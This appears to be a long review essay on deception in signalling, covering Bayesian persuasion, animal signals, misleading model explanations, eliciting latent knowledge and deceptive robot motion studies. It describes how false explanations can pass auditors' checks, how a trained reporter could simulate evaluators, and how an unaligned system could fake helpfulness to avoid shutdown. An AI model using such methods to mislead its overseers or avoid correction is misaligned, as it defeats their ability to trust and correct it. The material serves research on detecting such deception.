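In their main example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict, whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and both mistakes are equally bad in her eyes. Both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate (which witnesses to call, which forensic tests to order) and must report the result honestly. The best investigation for him reports "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent ones. For a hundred defendants, the results look like this:

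| | Report "guilty" | Report "innocent" |
|---|---|---|
| 30 guilty defendants | 30 | 0 |
| 70 innocent defendants | 30 | 40 |

When the report is "guilty", the chance of guilt is exactly one half. The judge is then indifferent between convicting and acquitting, and by assumption she convicts. The prosecutor could make her prefer to convict by accusing slightly fewer innocent people. She convicts 60 defendants out of 100, although she knows that 70 are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get as many convictions as possible.

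None of her beliefs is mistaken. She assigns guilt a probability of 0.5 in 60 cases and 0 in the other 40, so the average is 0.3, the same as before the investigation. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender can spread out a rational receiver's beliefs in any way, as long as their average equals her prior.

The judge gains nothing from the investigation. She is right in 70 cases out of 100, just as she would be if there were no investigation and she acquitted everyone. A fully accurate test would have made her right every time. The 30 innocent people she convicts are worse off. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that even a little more evidence would help her after a report of "guilty", since she is undecided at that point.

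A sender can therefore steer what an informed observer does without making her beliefs wrong on average. Her beliefs will be wrong on average only if one of her assumptions is false. Suppose the judge believes that the test never accuses an innocent person. She will convict the same 60 defendants, but now with complete certainty, and half of them will be innocent. A prosecutor who knew about her mistake could use a test that reports "guilty" for everybody, and the judge would convict all 100. Her average belief in guilt would then be 1 instead of 0.3. She reasons as well as before, but from a false model of the sender. A false prior could also mislead her, for example if guilt were much rarer than she thinks.

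Kamenica and Gentzkow conclude, similarly, that if persuasion systematically harms the people it targets, those people are probably not fully rational. They apply this to industry-funded research, which often seems to favour the industry. In their model of a lobbyist and a politician who understands the lobbyist's aims, the lobbyist commissions either a fully revealing study or none, except in a borderline case. If slanted studies help lobbyists in practice, the audience may not see through them, the lobbyists may be able to doctor the results, or the two parties' preferences may differ from those the model assumes.

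So the office manager needs to know how often robots mislead her and in which situations. That wouldn't tell her whether a particular robot was misleading her, but her confidence would match how often she is right, so she could act sensibly on a belief she held with 60% confidence.

Kamenica and Gentzkow make two strong assumptions, that the receiver knows the sender's policy and that the sender cannot suppress or alter the result. Kamenica (2019), reviewing the later research, includes the first in the definition of the subject. Kamenica and Gentzkow defend both assumptions with cases in which outsiders enforce them. American prosecutors must disclose important evidence that favours the accused, and leading medical journals accept clinical trials only if the researchers registered them before enrolling patients. Wolitzky considers the commitment assumption "often inappropriate". Without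 it, the prosecutor would say "guilty" in every case, and the judge would ignore him and never convict. The robot's manager has no equivalent of a trial registry to consult, so she may be able to learn the robot's policy only by watching it for a long time.

### Mind-reading and manipulation in animals

Many animals respond to signals from rivals and possible mates even though they cannot look up one another's policies. Krebs and Dawkins (1984), in *Animal signals*, explain this with two processes they call mind-reading and manipulation, neither of which requires an animal to think about another's mind. Mind-reading means using signs to predict what another animal will do. In an example that Noble (1999) takes from them in *Cooperation, Conflict and the Evolution of Communication*, a dog sees an opponent's bared teeth, expects an attack and runs away. Once dogs react like this, manipulation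 becomes possible, because a dog with neither the strength nor the inclination to fight can bare its teeth and get the same result.

Krebs and Dawkins argue that animals are open to manipulation largely because their senses are tuned to read others, which gives the manipulator "a key with which he can unlock the other's nervous system". The office manager is vulnerable for the same reason. A person who inferred nothing from the robot's path would be safe from this kind of deception but would also learn nothing. In the animal case, no planner models the observer. Natural selection favours signals that influence the receiver, so steering can arise even though neither side understands what is going on.

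Receivers also evolve. If bared teeth often turn out to be a bluff, selection favours dogs that are harder to scare, and then dogs that growl and bristle as well as baring their teeth. Krebs and Dawkins predicted an arms race towards signals that take ever more effort to produce where interests conflict. Where both sides benefit, as when a hunting animal recruits a partner, they expected signals so quiet and easy to produce that they called them "conspiratorial whispers".

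Noble tested this verbal argument with mathematical models and simulated evolution. In his basic game, only the signaller knows whether a hidden state is "high" or "low", such as whether it has found food. Sending a signal reduces the signaller's fitness, and responding reduces the receiver's. Signalling evolved only when it was in the interests of both, and the animals then used the two available signals that reduced fitness least. Arms races involving larger losses of fitness never started. In a more complex simulation, signals did reduce fitness less as the two sides' interests coincided more clearly, so Noble accepts a modified version of the argument.

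Enquist, Arak and colleagues (2002) doubt that equilibrium models can settle such questions. These models allow only a few strategies and assume that the animals know everything about their environment. Under more realistic assumptions, the equilibrium disappears and exploitative strategies dominate, and evolution may often be in transition between temporary arrangements. The objection also applies to the models from economics, because "right on average" describes a receiver who has caught up with the sender. In the path-planning simulations by Cao and colleagues, the adaptive planner did well because it kept changing before the observer caught up.

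Even receivers that have caught up may keep responding to signals that are mostly false. *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls*, on wild tufted capuchin monkeys, explains that this can be stable if responding to a false signal does little harm and ignoring a true one does a lot. Suppose being caught by a leopard is 100 times as harmful to a monkey as running from one. The monkey should then run as long as more than one alarm in a hundred is real. Like the judge, the monkey can know exactly how unreliable the signal is and still do what the sender wants.

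### Signals that are expensive to fake

Many biologists thought signals could be reliable despite the problem of manipulation if they reduced the sender's fitness. Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975 that a peacock's tail is a handicap, which makes it reliable evidence of the male's quality. In 1990 Alan Grafen published a model in which signals are honest if low-quality males lose more fitness than high-quality males for the same increase in display. Biologists widely took this as proof of Zahavi's idea.

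Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, argue that biologists were wrong to treat Grafen's model as support for Zahavi's principle. Zahavi held that waste makes signals honest. In Grafen's model, males invest efficiently, each displaying as much as his condition allows, and signals stay honest because a weaker male would not gain by cheating. Penn and Számadó also argue that later theory has shown that the costs honest animals actually bear are neither necessary nor sufficient for honesty. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (2023) presents a more general model in which honest signals can have no cost or even benefit the animals that send them.

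The shutdown game of Ward and colleagues can illustrate the difference. With their numbers, an unaligned system gives up 2 points by helping and gains 20 by staying on, so it imitates an aligned one. If the stakes of helping rise from 1 point to 12, an unaligned system that helps gets −12 + 10 = −2, and one that refuses gets 12 − 10 = 2. It therefore refuses, and the human can trust helpfulness again. Aligned systems lose nothing by helping, since they like to help, so the signal stays honest because faking it would leave an unaligned system worse off.

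Seen this way, the office robot's path offers the manager more protection than the planners' model suggests. Starting along the coffee-only route costs a mail robot 6 extra units. If the manager knows that fooling her is worth less than 6 units to any mail robot, she can trust the path without knowing the errand. She must be right about both that limit and the robot's costs. If fooling her is worth more, the path protects her no better than the planners' model suggests. A spoken explanation usually costs the same whether it is true or false, so she can't apply this reasoning to it unless someone checks it later and penalises lies. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) models a case between free talk and verifiable evidence, in which the sender can lie but incurs a cost for doing so.

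### True statements that mislead

Deterring lies does not stop a sender from misleading people with true statements. The philosopher Paul Grice explained why in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). He argued that listeners expect a speaker to cooperate by saying enough, saying only what the speaker has grounds to believe, keeping to the point and being clear. If a remark seems to fall short, they look for a further meaning that would make it cooperative, which Grice called an *implicature*.

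In his best-known example, a teacher recommends a pupil for a job in philosophy and writes only that the pupil's English is excellent and his attendance regular. The reader assumes that the teacher knows the pupil's work and knows that more is wanted, and so concludes that the teacher thinks the pupil is no good at philosophy but is unwilling to write it. If the pupil were instead brilliant and the teacher wanted to keep him, the same letter would lead the reader to a false conclusion, although every word of it would be true. The reader could not tell from the letter which kind of teacher wrote it.

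Grice's account is weakest where speakers have their own aims, since it starts from cooperation. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer had asked a film producer under oath whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. The producer truthfully replied that his company had had one, but did not mention that he had too. The Supreme Court overturned his perjury conviction, ruling that the lawyer should have noticed the evasion and asked again. Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson's *Relevance* (1986) makes a more general objection. It argues that speaker and listener need to share only the aim that the listener understands, and that a listener can work out what a speaker is suggesting without assuming any further cooperation, then decide separately whether to believe it.

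Economists have modelled a listener who assumes the worst about whatever is left out. In work that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom began in 1981, the sender can withhold information but cannot lie. Suppose each robot can show or withhold its fault log but cannot alter it. If the manager assumes that any robot withholding its log has the worst one possible, every robot with a better log has reason to show it, and withholding a log no longer misleads her. She fills gaps with the worst case, whereas Grice's reader fills them with what a helpful speaker would have meant. Her method works only if she knows that the log exists. It does not help with an errand or a fault she has never thought of, because she does not notice that anything is missing.

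### Epistemic vigilance

Real listeners are less trusting than Grice's reader and less suspicious than this manager. Sperber and colleagues, in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), argue that humans have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation. Some assess whether a speaker is competent and well-meaning, and others compare a claim with what the listener already believes. The argument is partly evolutionary and is similar to Noble's result. People would have stopped listening to one another if listening had not benefited them on average. Because speakers often have reason to deceive, listening would not have benefited them without some such protection.

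The philosopher Kourken Michaelian objected in 2013 that people are too bad at catching lies for vigilance to explain why communication is reliable. A review of experiments by Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo (2006) had found that people correctly tell lies from truths about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Michaelian concluded that communication is reliable mainly because speakers are mostly honest. Sperber replied that speakers are honest because listeners are vigilant, since a liar risks losing their trust. The experiments don't settle this disagreement, because in most of them people judged a stranger's statement on the spot. They had no chance to check the facts or to remember who had lied before, and vigilance about sources depends on both.

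Michaelian's objection is stronger when a listener gets only one explanation from an unfamiliar machine. The supervisor in the damaged building has no record of the robot's earlier statements to judge it by, and the robot loses nothing if he never finds out that it lied. He can compare its explanation with what he believes about the building, but the planner has searched for an explanation that fits those beliefs, so the lie will seem as plausible to him as the truth.

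## Proofs and arguments that a false account can pass the observer's checks

The supervisor in the damaged building could check the robot's explanation by walking over to the door. People can also check computer programs, for example by comparing an explanation with the program's other decisions, sending in test cases, or training the program on questions whose answers they know. Researchers have shown that several of these checks can fail to detect a false account. In each argument, two accounts of a system agree on everything the observer tests, but only one is true.

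### A perfect match with the wrong reason

Most methods for explaining an opaque model look for the explanation with the highest fidelity, the one whose predictions most often match the model's. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) point out in *How do I fool you?* that these methods rely on the assumption that a high-fidelity explanation will also reveal the model's biases, and they prove that it might not.

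In their setting, the explanation is a simple model, such as a short list of if-then rules, and a person reads it to decide whether to trust the system. An explanation is *misleading* if the person's decision is wrong, so an explanation that makes people distrust a trustworthy system is also misleading.

To predict what people will trust, Lakkaraju and Bastani sort the system's inputs into three groups. People expect the system to use *desired features*, think it must not use *prohibited features*, such as race in a decision about bail, and don't mind whether it uses the rest. An explanation is acceptable if it includes the desired features and leaves out the prohibited ones. Lakkaraju and Bastani assume that people trust a system if its explanation is acceptable and has high enough fidelity. They tested this simplification on law students.

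An explanation can have perfect fidelity and still be misleading by this standard (Theorem 3.1). The proof is an example in which each person has a desired feature x₁, which follows a bell curve centred on zero, and a prohibited feature x₂, which always equals x₁. The system outputs 1 if x₂ is at least 0, and otherwise 0. The explanation is the same rule with x₁ in place of x₂. Because the two features are always equal, the two rules never disagree, and fidelity is exactly 1. The explanation is still misleading, because it mentions only the desired feature when the system uses only the prohibited one. If postcodes and debts matched this closely, the auditor who tried the debt rule on a thousand old loan applications would find a thousand matches instead of 940.

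Even if two features never differ in the data, it matters which of them the system uses once somebody acts on the explanation. An applicant who pays off the debts without moving house now has features that differ, and the bank's program will still refuse the loan. Fidelity is an average over the cases in the data, which include nobody like this applicant. The theorem therefore applies to an observer who tests only cases that already occur. An auditor who could enter an invented person with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1 would get a 0 where the explanation predicts a 1, and would refute the explanation with a single query.

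Real features rarely match perfectly, so Theorem 3.2 deals with approximate matches. It uses four quantities, each of them a share of cases:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| L(E, B) | how often the system disagrees with the best explanation of it, acceptable or not |
| ε_R | how often the system disagrees with the best substitute that uses only acceptable features |
| ε_A | how much fidelity one loses by explaining that substitute only in acceptable terms |
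| ε₊ | how much disagreement the person will tolerate |

Suppose people would not trust the system if they knew how it worked. The theorem states that a misleading explanation exists if L(E, B) + 2ε_R + ε_A ≤ ε₊. If L(E, B) is 0.02 and ε_R and ε_A are both 0.01, the left side is 0.05, so a person who is satisfied with 95 percent fidelity can end up trusting the system. ε_R counts twice because the proof swaps the system for its substitute and later swaps back.

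The most important of these quantities is ε_R, which is small when the permitted features carry almost the same information as the prohibited ones. In that case, asking for higher fidelity gives little protection. A sum above ε₊ doesn't guarantee safety either, because the theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary.

### The bouncer problem

The auditor has a thousand decisions to compare, but most people who ask for an explanation have only the decision about themselves. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares them to someone whom a nightclub bouncer turns away because of skin colour. The bouncer won't admit this, since it is illegal, and gives a reason that the person is likely to accept. A company that makes decisions over the internet can do the same, because users send in their data and receive a decision and a reason, but cannot inspect the program.

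Le Merrer and Trédan make assumptions that favour the user. The company always explains its decision with a rule that would lead to it, such as "nobody with white shoes gets in". The user can check that the rule applies to her and fits the decision, but not whether the company applies it to everyone else. The company doesn't want to mention certain features, for legal or commercial reasons. A program is *legitimate* if changing only those features never changes its decision. The *bouncer problem* is to find out whether the program is legitimate from a given number of requests.

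A user who makes only one request cannot detect a false explanation. Whatever decision she receives, some legitimate program would have made the same decision about her, and a reason that fits such a program passes both of her checks. Exactly half of all legitimate programs agree with any given decision, because each has a legitimate counterpart that decides every case the other way. Le Merrer and Trédan have therefore proved for a single explanation from a remote service what Sreedharan and colleagues only asserted about watching a robot.

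A user who makes further requests may expose an illegitimate program by finding what Le Merrer and Trédan call an *incoherent pair*, two cases that match in every permitted feature but receive different decisions. A legitimate program never produces such a pair, and every other program produces at least one, so a user who tried all possible inputs would be certain to learn whether the program is legitimate. Nobody can try them all for a program with many features, and Facebook has used up to 893 to place advertisements. A user who stops earlier without finding a pair has not proved that none exists.

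To estimate how much searching a user would have to do, Le Merrer and Trédan used a public dataset of 1,000 German bank customers. They trained 30 small neural networks to predict credit risk and treated employment, sex and status, age, and being a foreigner as hidden features. They exchanged the values of these features between real customers. Exchanging all four at once changed the prediction in 4.25 percent of tests, while exchanging only sex and status changed it in 0.27 percent. By their calculation, to be 99 percent confident that a program is legitimate, a user has to test 160 pairs when exchanging all four features and 2,555 when exchanging only sex and status. A direct calculation from the two average rates gives about 110 and 1,700, which is still more than a single loan applicant could test.

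A group has a better chance of detecting a false explanation, especially if the discrimination is strong. Suppose that half of the applicants from a favoured group get a loan but only 40 percent of otherwise identical applicants from another group do, and that nobody loses a loan by belonging to the favoured group. A formula in the paper implies that 10 percent of matched pairs are incoherent, so 44 pairs give a 99 percent chance of finding at least one. If only 5 percent of the disadvantaged group get a loan, 8 pairs are enough. Associations already test nightclubs this way, by sending people who differ only in the feature under suspicion.

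Testers face other obstacles. The company can limit the number of requests or recognise invented profiles. It may also use undisclosed features, so that two applicants who seem identical to the testers differ in something the program uses. Le Merrer and Trédan suggest that users pool their real results, much as researchers once used 43 Uber accounts to study how Uber's prices rose at busy times. Such a pool would need to protect its members' private data.

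The bank's wording also affects what a second request can reveal. If the bank wrote that high debts lead to refusal, an applicant who pays off the debts and is refused again has not shown a contradiction, because the bank can give a second reason. A loan to another applicant with equally high debts would contradict the letter. If the bank instead wrote that the applicant would have got the loan with an income 10,000 euros higher, the claim is easier to test, because the applicant can check it alone.

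### When the explainer has something to lose

Explanations of this last type are called *counterfactual*, and they too leave the bank a lot of choice. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative situations, in which everyone wants the most helpful explanation, from adversarial ones. The situation is cooperative when a company develops a skin cancer detector with doctors, but adversarial when a bank refuses a loan, because the bank knows that the applicant may use the explanation to contest the refusal.

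Bordt and colleagues argue that the bank can protect itself without stating anything false, by choosing among the explanations that standard methods produce. They found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person in the German credit data. On another dataset, they applied four common methods for measuring how much each feature contributed to a decision. For the same person and the same model, one method gave a large share to the first feature, while another ranked the ninth feature highest.

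The bank also chooses the model. Bordt and colleagues trained two different models on diabetes data. The models agreed on 94 percent of their predictions, but their explanations differed even for a patient on whom they agreed. Some explanation methods compare each person with a reference group, which the bank can also choose. In a constructed example with two groups, switching the reference from one group to the whole population moved almost all of the weight from one feature to another.

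In a further test, Bordt and colleagues took a classifier that recognised breast cancer with 96 percent accuracy and trained it again on random labels. The explanations of the two versions were hard to tell apart, which raises doubts about how much a reader can learn from such explanations.

They conclude that a complicated model usually has no single true reason for a decision, so nobody could show that the bank's choice was wrong. This is compatible with the proofs above, in which one account is true and the other false, because the two arguments are about different questions. How much the postcode contributed to a refusal depends on how one measures contributions. But for any program, there is a definite answer to whether changing only the postcode would ever change the decision. Le Merrer and Trédan say that a program uses a feature if changing that feature alone would ever do so. A bank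 that ranks debts above the postcode may therefore be picking a convenient account from several defensible ones, but a bank that uses the postcode and denies it is giving a false account.

Bordt and colleagues say that an outside examiner who can send test cases to the program should ignore the explanations and test the decisions, because she designs the tests herself, whereas the bank designed the explanations. With access to the source code, she could rule out crude manipulation, but she still couldn't tell which explanation was correct.

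The advice is sound for someone with that kind of access. A written reason can still help everyone else, because it commits the bank to a claim that other applicants can compare with their own cases. Bordt and colleagues overlook this when they go further and call post-hoc explanations useless once an examiner can query the program. Their criticism also does not extend to cooperative uses such as finding faults in a model. They expect models simple enough for people to read directly to be harder to manipulate, though they knew of no research that had tested this between parties with opposing interests.

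### Proof of where an explanation came from

Cryptography may offer a remedy, Le Merrer and Trédan suggest. Some cryptographic protocols let cloud storage customers check that a provider still has their files, and others let a provider prove that it carried out a computation correctly. In 2019 the two researchers knew of no comparable protocol for explanations, and they called for research on one.

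The bank could publish a *commitment* before it accepts any applications. This is a string of characters that ties the bank to one program without revealing how the program works. With every refusal, the bank would send a reason and a mathematical proof that both the decision and the reason came from the committed program by a stated method. The applicant's computer could verify the proof without seeing the program. The bank could then no longer justify a decision by describing a program that did not make it, which is the deception that a single request cannot expose.

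Such a proof would show where the explanation came from, but not whether it gave the right cause. In the example behind Theorem 3.1, a method that searches for high fidelity could produce an explanation based on the debts even though the program uses only the postcode. The proof would still be valid, because the method ran as stated. The choices that Bordt and colleagues describe would also remain. A regulator could remove some of them by prescribing the method and the reference group, but the bank would still choose the program and its inputs. An input labelled "regional risk score" could be the postcode.

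A proof about the program itself would be more useful. For instance, the bank might prove that the committed program never changes its decision when only the postcode changes. This would answer Le Merrer and Trédan's question for a single applicant without any test cases. But the program could still reach much the same decisions through other features that are correlated with the postcode.

### Answers that people would believe

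In the cases so far, someone had a reason to hide something. The same difficulty can arise when developers want honest answers and train a system to give them. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) illustrate this in *Eliciting latent knowledge* with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault.

One part of this system, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. People judge the forecasts, and the system carries out a plan whose forecast looks good. But a forecast can also look good because somebody will tamper with the camera. To predict the false picture correctly, the predictor must contain information about the tampering. To get at this information, the developers add a *reporter*, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They train it on cases so simple that people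 are sure of the answers.

This training could produce two different kinds of reporter. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's information about the diamond into human terms. A *human simulator* works out what a person who watched the video would believe and reports that.

| What happens | What the camera shows | What a person believes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
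| The diamond stays | Diamond | It is there | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty stand | It is gone | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it after tampering with the camera | Diamond | It is there | "No" | "Yes" |

The training cases are like those in the top two rows, where both reporters give the same answers and so get the same score. If the training set accidentally includes a case from the bottom row with a mistaken human label, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces the mistake. Training that rewards whatever answers people approve of has the same flaw. A cryptographic proof would not help either, because both reporters' answers do come from the system.

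#### What training can guarantee

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turns this argument into theorems. The paper calls an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the most probable according to the system's own model of the world. It also extends the human simulator to cover any evaluator, such as an automated grader.

If the evaluator makes mistakes during training in a pattern that the system can learn, every system that performs optimally under all conditions will simulate the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a simulator. Suppose an engineer labels code as correct or faulty and gets every label right. A program trained on the labels could learn to recognise either correct code or code that the engineer would call correct. The results would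 differ only for code with faults too subtle for the engineer to see.

The theorem about flawless evaluators assumes that training doesn't favour any one system over others that do equally well on the training cases. Actual training methods do favour some solutions, and Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible that they would favour the honest reporter, because the predictor has already computed what is going on. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee of honesty, but it doesn't show that dishonest reporters are likely. It is stronger than it looks because it holds even though Friedl and colleagues assume that people and the system divide the world into the same variables, which removes a major difficulty. They leave open whether training that uses the system's internal workings could do better.

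#### Proposed solutions

Christiano and colleagues look for a method that would work in the worst case. One plays a builder who proposes a method, and another plays a breaker who looks for a conceivable system that would defeat it.

Some proposals improve the labels. Someone who planned the tampering could label the case, since she knows what happened, or AI assistants could help people understand more complicated plans. The breaker replies that the reporter could then simulate a better-informed person, and would still answer wrongly when the tampering exploits facts that neither the people nor their assistants understand.

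Other proposals keep the same labels but penalise features that a human simulator is likely to have. One is complexity, since a human simulator needs a complete model of how people reason, while a direct translator needs only something like a dictionary. But if the predictor is huge and its concepts are very different from human ones, the dictionary could be more complex than the model of human reasoning. Another is reliance on the last stages of the predictor's calculations, where the forecast of the video appears. Penalising this fails if a thief disables the camera before deciding whether to steal anything, because what people will believe is then settled before what will happen to the diamond.

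Developers could also compare the reporter's answers across many similar cases and penalise inconsistencies. Christiano and colleagues suspect that a human simulator could learn to keep its answers consistent, but they call their argument for this "very far from watertight".

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, which had published their report, invited outsiders to contribute ideas. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. One contestant suggested that small changes in the world should lead to small changes in the answers. Suppose a thief puts up a screen in front of the camera a little faster on each attempt, until it goes up between two frames of the video. The human simulator's answer then jumps from "no" to "yes", although almost nothing has changed in the room. The centre objected that a predictor might store its information as sentences,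 in which adding "not" is a tiny change with a large effect on the meaning.

Many contestants proposed rewarding the reporter when its answers helped a second AI system with some task. The centre replied that the reporter could pass on coded information through answers nobody can check, such as answers about the dark side of the moon. It still gave prizes to the better versions of this idea, because defeating them took more pessimistic assumptions. All these counterexamples describe systems that could exist, but they don't show how often the methods would fail on systems people actually build.

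#### The problem in 2026

None of the proposals has become an accepted solution. The Alignment Research Center has since concentrated on the inside of neural networks. In *Returning to ARC*, its executive director says the plan is to find explanations of how networks produce their behaviour and use them to detect misalignment. The work is still at a basic stage, and the centre's recent contest is about estimating the behaviour of networks with random settings. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a critic doubts that such explanations would reliably cover a network's scheming if the scheming did not affect its measured performance. Someone who has returned to the centre replied that it had much clearer answers to most of the critic's questions in 2026 than in 2025.

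*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a language model on human evaluations of differing quality and tells it the quality of each one. Users then ask the model for the answer that an ideal evaluator would accept. Because no ideal evaluator took part in the training, the model has to extrapolate. It might extrapolate to the truth, or only to what a somewhat better-informed person would believe, and people cannot tell which from the training labels.

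The paper also cites earlier findings that a language model's internal activity can indicate whether a statement is true even when the model's text is misleading. These findings support the idea that the model contains knowledge a direct translator could report, but they do not show that training will produce such a translator. In 2026 Anthropic still counted eliciting latent knowledge among the alignment tasks that are hard to supervise, where flawed human judgement can let errors pass unnoticed.

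## Experiments with robot movement

The proofs about explanations show that a false account can pass an observer's checks, but they don't show how often people believe one. Researchers have studied this most directly with moving robots. They can stop a motion halfway, ask people where the robot is heading, and compare the answers with its real goal. *Deceptive robot motion* (Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa, 2015) reports seven studies, starting with how people would make a robot mislead someone and ending with a game over several rounds.

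### Putting a decoy in place of the goal

In most of these studies, a robot moves towards one of two objects and an observer tries to tell which. Dragan and colleagues assume that the observer uses much the same formula as the office manager, so the less efficient the robot's motion is compared with the best way to reach an object, the less likely she thinks that object is the goal. Because the motion is not finished, they calculate its efficiency as if the robot will complete it in the most efficient way.

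A planner for legible motion starts with the direct path and bends it step by step to make the true goal seem as probable as possible to an observer over the whole motion. To mislead the observer, Dragan and colleagues replaced the probability of the true goal with the probability of a decoy. The rest of the calculation stays the same, and the motion still has to end at the true goal. Designers of honest robots can also use this calculation to check whether a motion would accidentally mislead people.

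The formula also covers two other strategies. An ambiguous motion obfuscates by keeping the two probabilities as close together as possible. A switching motion points first to one object and then to the other.

People come up with all three strategies themselves. In study 1, six people and a professional animator drew paths to hide where a disc on a screen was going. About two thirds of the six people's paths exaggerated the movement towards a decoy, 14 percent switched and about 5 percent were ambiguous. In study 5, six people reached for real objects, and three of them exaggerated. Another moved to the decoy in the ordinary way, and pointed out that exaggerating would make an opponent in a game suspicious. The planners' model predicts the same problem for a robot that exaggerates to an observer who can doubt her own list of goals.

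One motion can also inform some observers and mislead others. In *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026) adapted the decoy model to observers who each see only part of the floor. Compared with the direct path, a path in one of their simulations raised the legibility score from 0.44 to 0.54 for a trusted observer and lowered it from 0.44 to 0.29 for an adversary. This worked because the two observers saw different parts of the path. When one observer's view lay entirely inside the other's, the trusted observer learned less than from the direct path.

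### Guesses about a single motion

In the second study, 234 online participants each watched one video of the moving disc. The disc followed either the direct path or one of three misleading paths: the planner's, the animator's or one from the first study. The video stopped at one of three points, and the participants guessed the goal and rated their confidence. All three misleading paths produced significantly more wrong guesses than the direct one.

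The planner's path turned smoothly towards the true goal, so by the last stopping point 65 percent of those who saw it guessed correctly. The path from study 1 fooled people for longer by circling the decoy, and some participants said the disc was "hovering" there. The planner could not have found this trick, because its formula includes only the cost of a motion and nothing about the special meaning of circling.

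Study 3 compared the three strategies with 313 participants and six stopping points. Exaggeration worked best, as the formula predicts, followed by ambiguity and then switching. The ambiguous disc moved straight up the middle, where the formula gives each goal a probability of about one half. Many participants were unsure, but a surprising number, which Dragan and colleagues don't report, were very confident that the disc was "clearly" heading for one of the two goals. The motion gave them no reason for that confidence, and in the planners' model obfuscation leaves the observer uncertain.

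In study 4, 120 online participants judged the motion of a real robot arm reaching for one of two bottles. The misleading motion again led to far more wrong guesses than the direct one. One participant reasoned that the arm's first movement would be inefficient if the robot wanted the other bottle, which is the assumption the planner exploits. When the arm turned towards the true goal, some participants thought it was adjusting its angle. A few guessed correctly from the start, but their reasons were based on mistaken ideas about how the arm worked.

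People in these studies had to choose between two visible goals, so they could not express the suspicion that protects the office manager from exaggerated signals. When Sreedharan and colleagues let people answer "neither", nearly everyone who saw an exaggerated path gave that answer. Dragan and colleagues' participants might have been harder to fool with that option. Each of them also judged only one short clip and lost nothing by being wrong, so the results don't show how much people would risk on a guess they were forced to make.

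### Reactions to a robot that misleads

In study 6, twelve people played a game in person against the robot arm. They had to work out which of two bottles it was about to grab and take that bottle first. The arm moved directly in two practice rounds, then used a misleading motion in the real one.

Afterwards, seven of the twelve thought that the robot had deceived them on purpose. Of the other five, two thought that a programmer had designed the motion by hand, and three thought that the arm had to move that way, for instance because "it had to stretch its arm out". All twelve had seen which bottle the arm went for in the end, so learning the true goal was not enough to show everyone that the robot had steered them. A person who blames the mechanics of the arm has no reason to be more careful next time.

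The participants' trust in the robot fell, while their rating of it as an opponent rose. They also found it more engaging, but this change was not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. One player who thought the deception was intentional trusted the robot as much as before because it had not broken any rules. Others said it had played fairly, but they now knew it could trick them. The changes seemed larger among those who thought the deception was intentional, but the evidence is weak because the two groups had only seven and five people.

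*The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (Kim, El-Helou and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar mix of reactions in a larger experiment. The researchers built an arm that imitates street sellers who tease customers by pulling the cone away. Ninety people each experienced a straightforward handover and a teasing one in person, in random order. They enjoyed the teasing robot more and rated it as slightly more competent, but also as less safe, less reliable, less transparent and less ethical. The length of the teasing made no significant difference.

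Some of this loss of trust may have little to do with deception, since a robot that keeps pulling an object away is less reliable at handing it over. The customer also discovers each trick within a second or so, so the experiment provides little evidence about trust in a robot whose deception people never notice. People may not lose any trust in that case.

### Six rounds with the same robot

Study 7 had 51 online participants, who each watched a disc move towards one of two goals in six rounds. In every round they guessed the goal at the midpoint, then watched the rest of the motion and learned the answer. For one group, the disc always exaggerated its motion towards the decoy, the goal it was not heading for. For a second group, it always moved ambiguously. For the third, it exaggerated towards the decoy in the first round, then mixed false signals with truthful, legible ones.

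In the first round, the exaggerated motion fooled everyone who saw it, while the ambiguous one fooled about 40 percent. The exaggerated motion then lost much of its effect, and by the last round it misled significantly fewer people than the ambiguous one. The two strategies did not differ significantly over all six rounds. The mixture produced more wrong guesses than either.

Dragan and colleagues derived the mixture from a simple game. In each round the robot signals either its true goal or the decoy, and the person either trusts the signal or assumes the opposite. The person gains a point for a correct guess and loses one for a wrong guess. The robot's score is always the reverse, which makes this a *zero-sum game*. The table shows the person's score:

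| | Robot signals its true goal | Robot signals the decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Person trusts the signal | 1 | −1 |
| Person assumes the opposite | −1 | 1 |

Let p be the share of rounds in which the robot signals the decoy. A person who always trusts the signal scores 1 − 2p on average, and a person who always assumes the opposite scores 2p − 1. Trusting the signal therefore averages 0.4 points per round when p is 0.3, as does assuming the opposite when p is 0.7. Both strategies average zero only when p = 0.5, so this is the best the robot can do against a person who has learned how often it signals the decoy. At that value, signals from the office manager's robots carry no information.

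The mixture did better than the game predicts because people had not worked out the robot's habits. In the later rounds they still tended to believe the signal, so they were wrong more often when it was false than when it was true. They seem to have kept trusting it because it was sometimes true. Against someone who always trusts the signal, however, the robot would mislead more by lying every time. The advantage of a half-and-half mixture is that nobody can exploit it, however much they learn about the robot.

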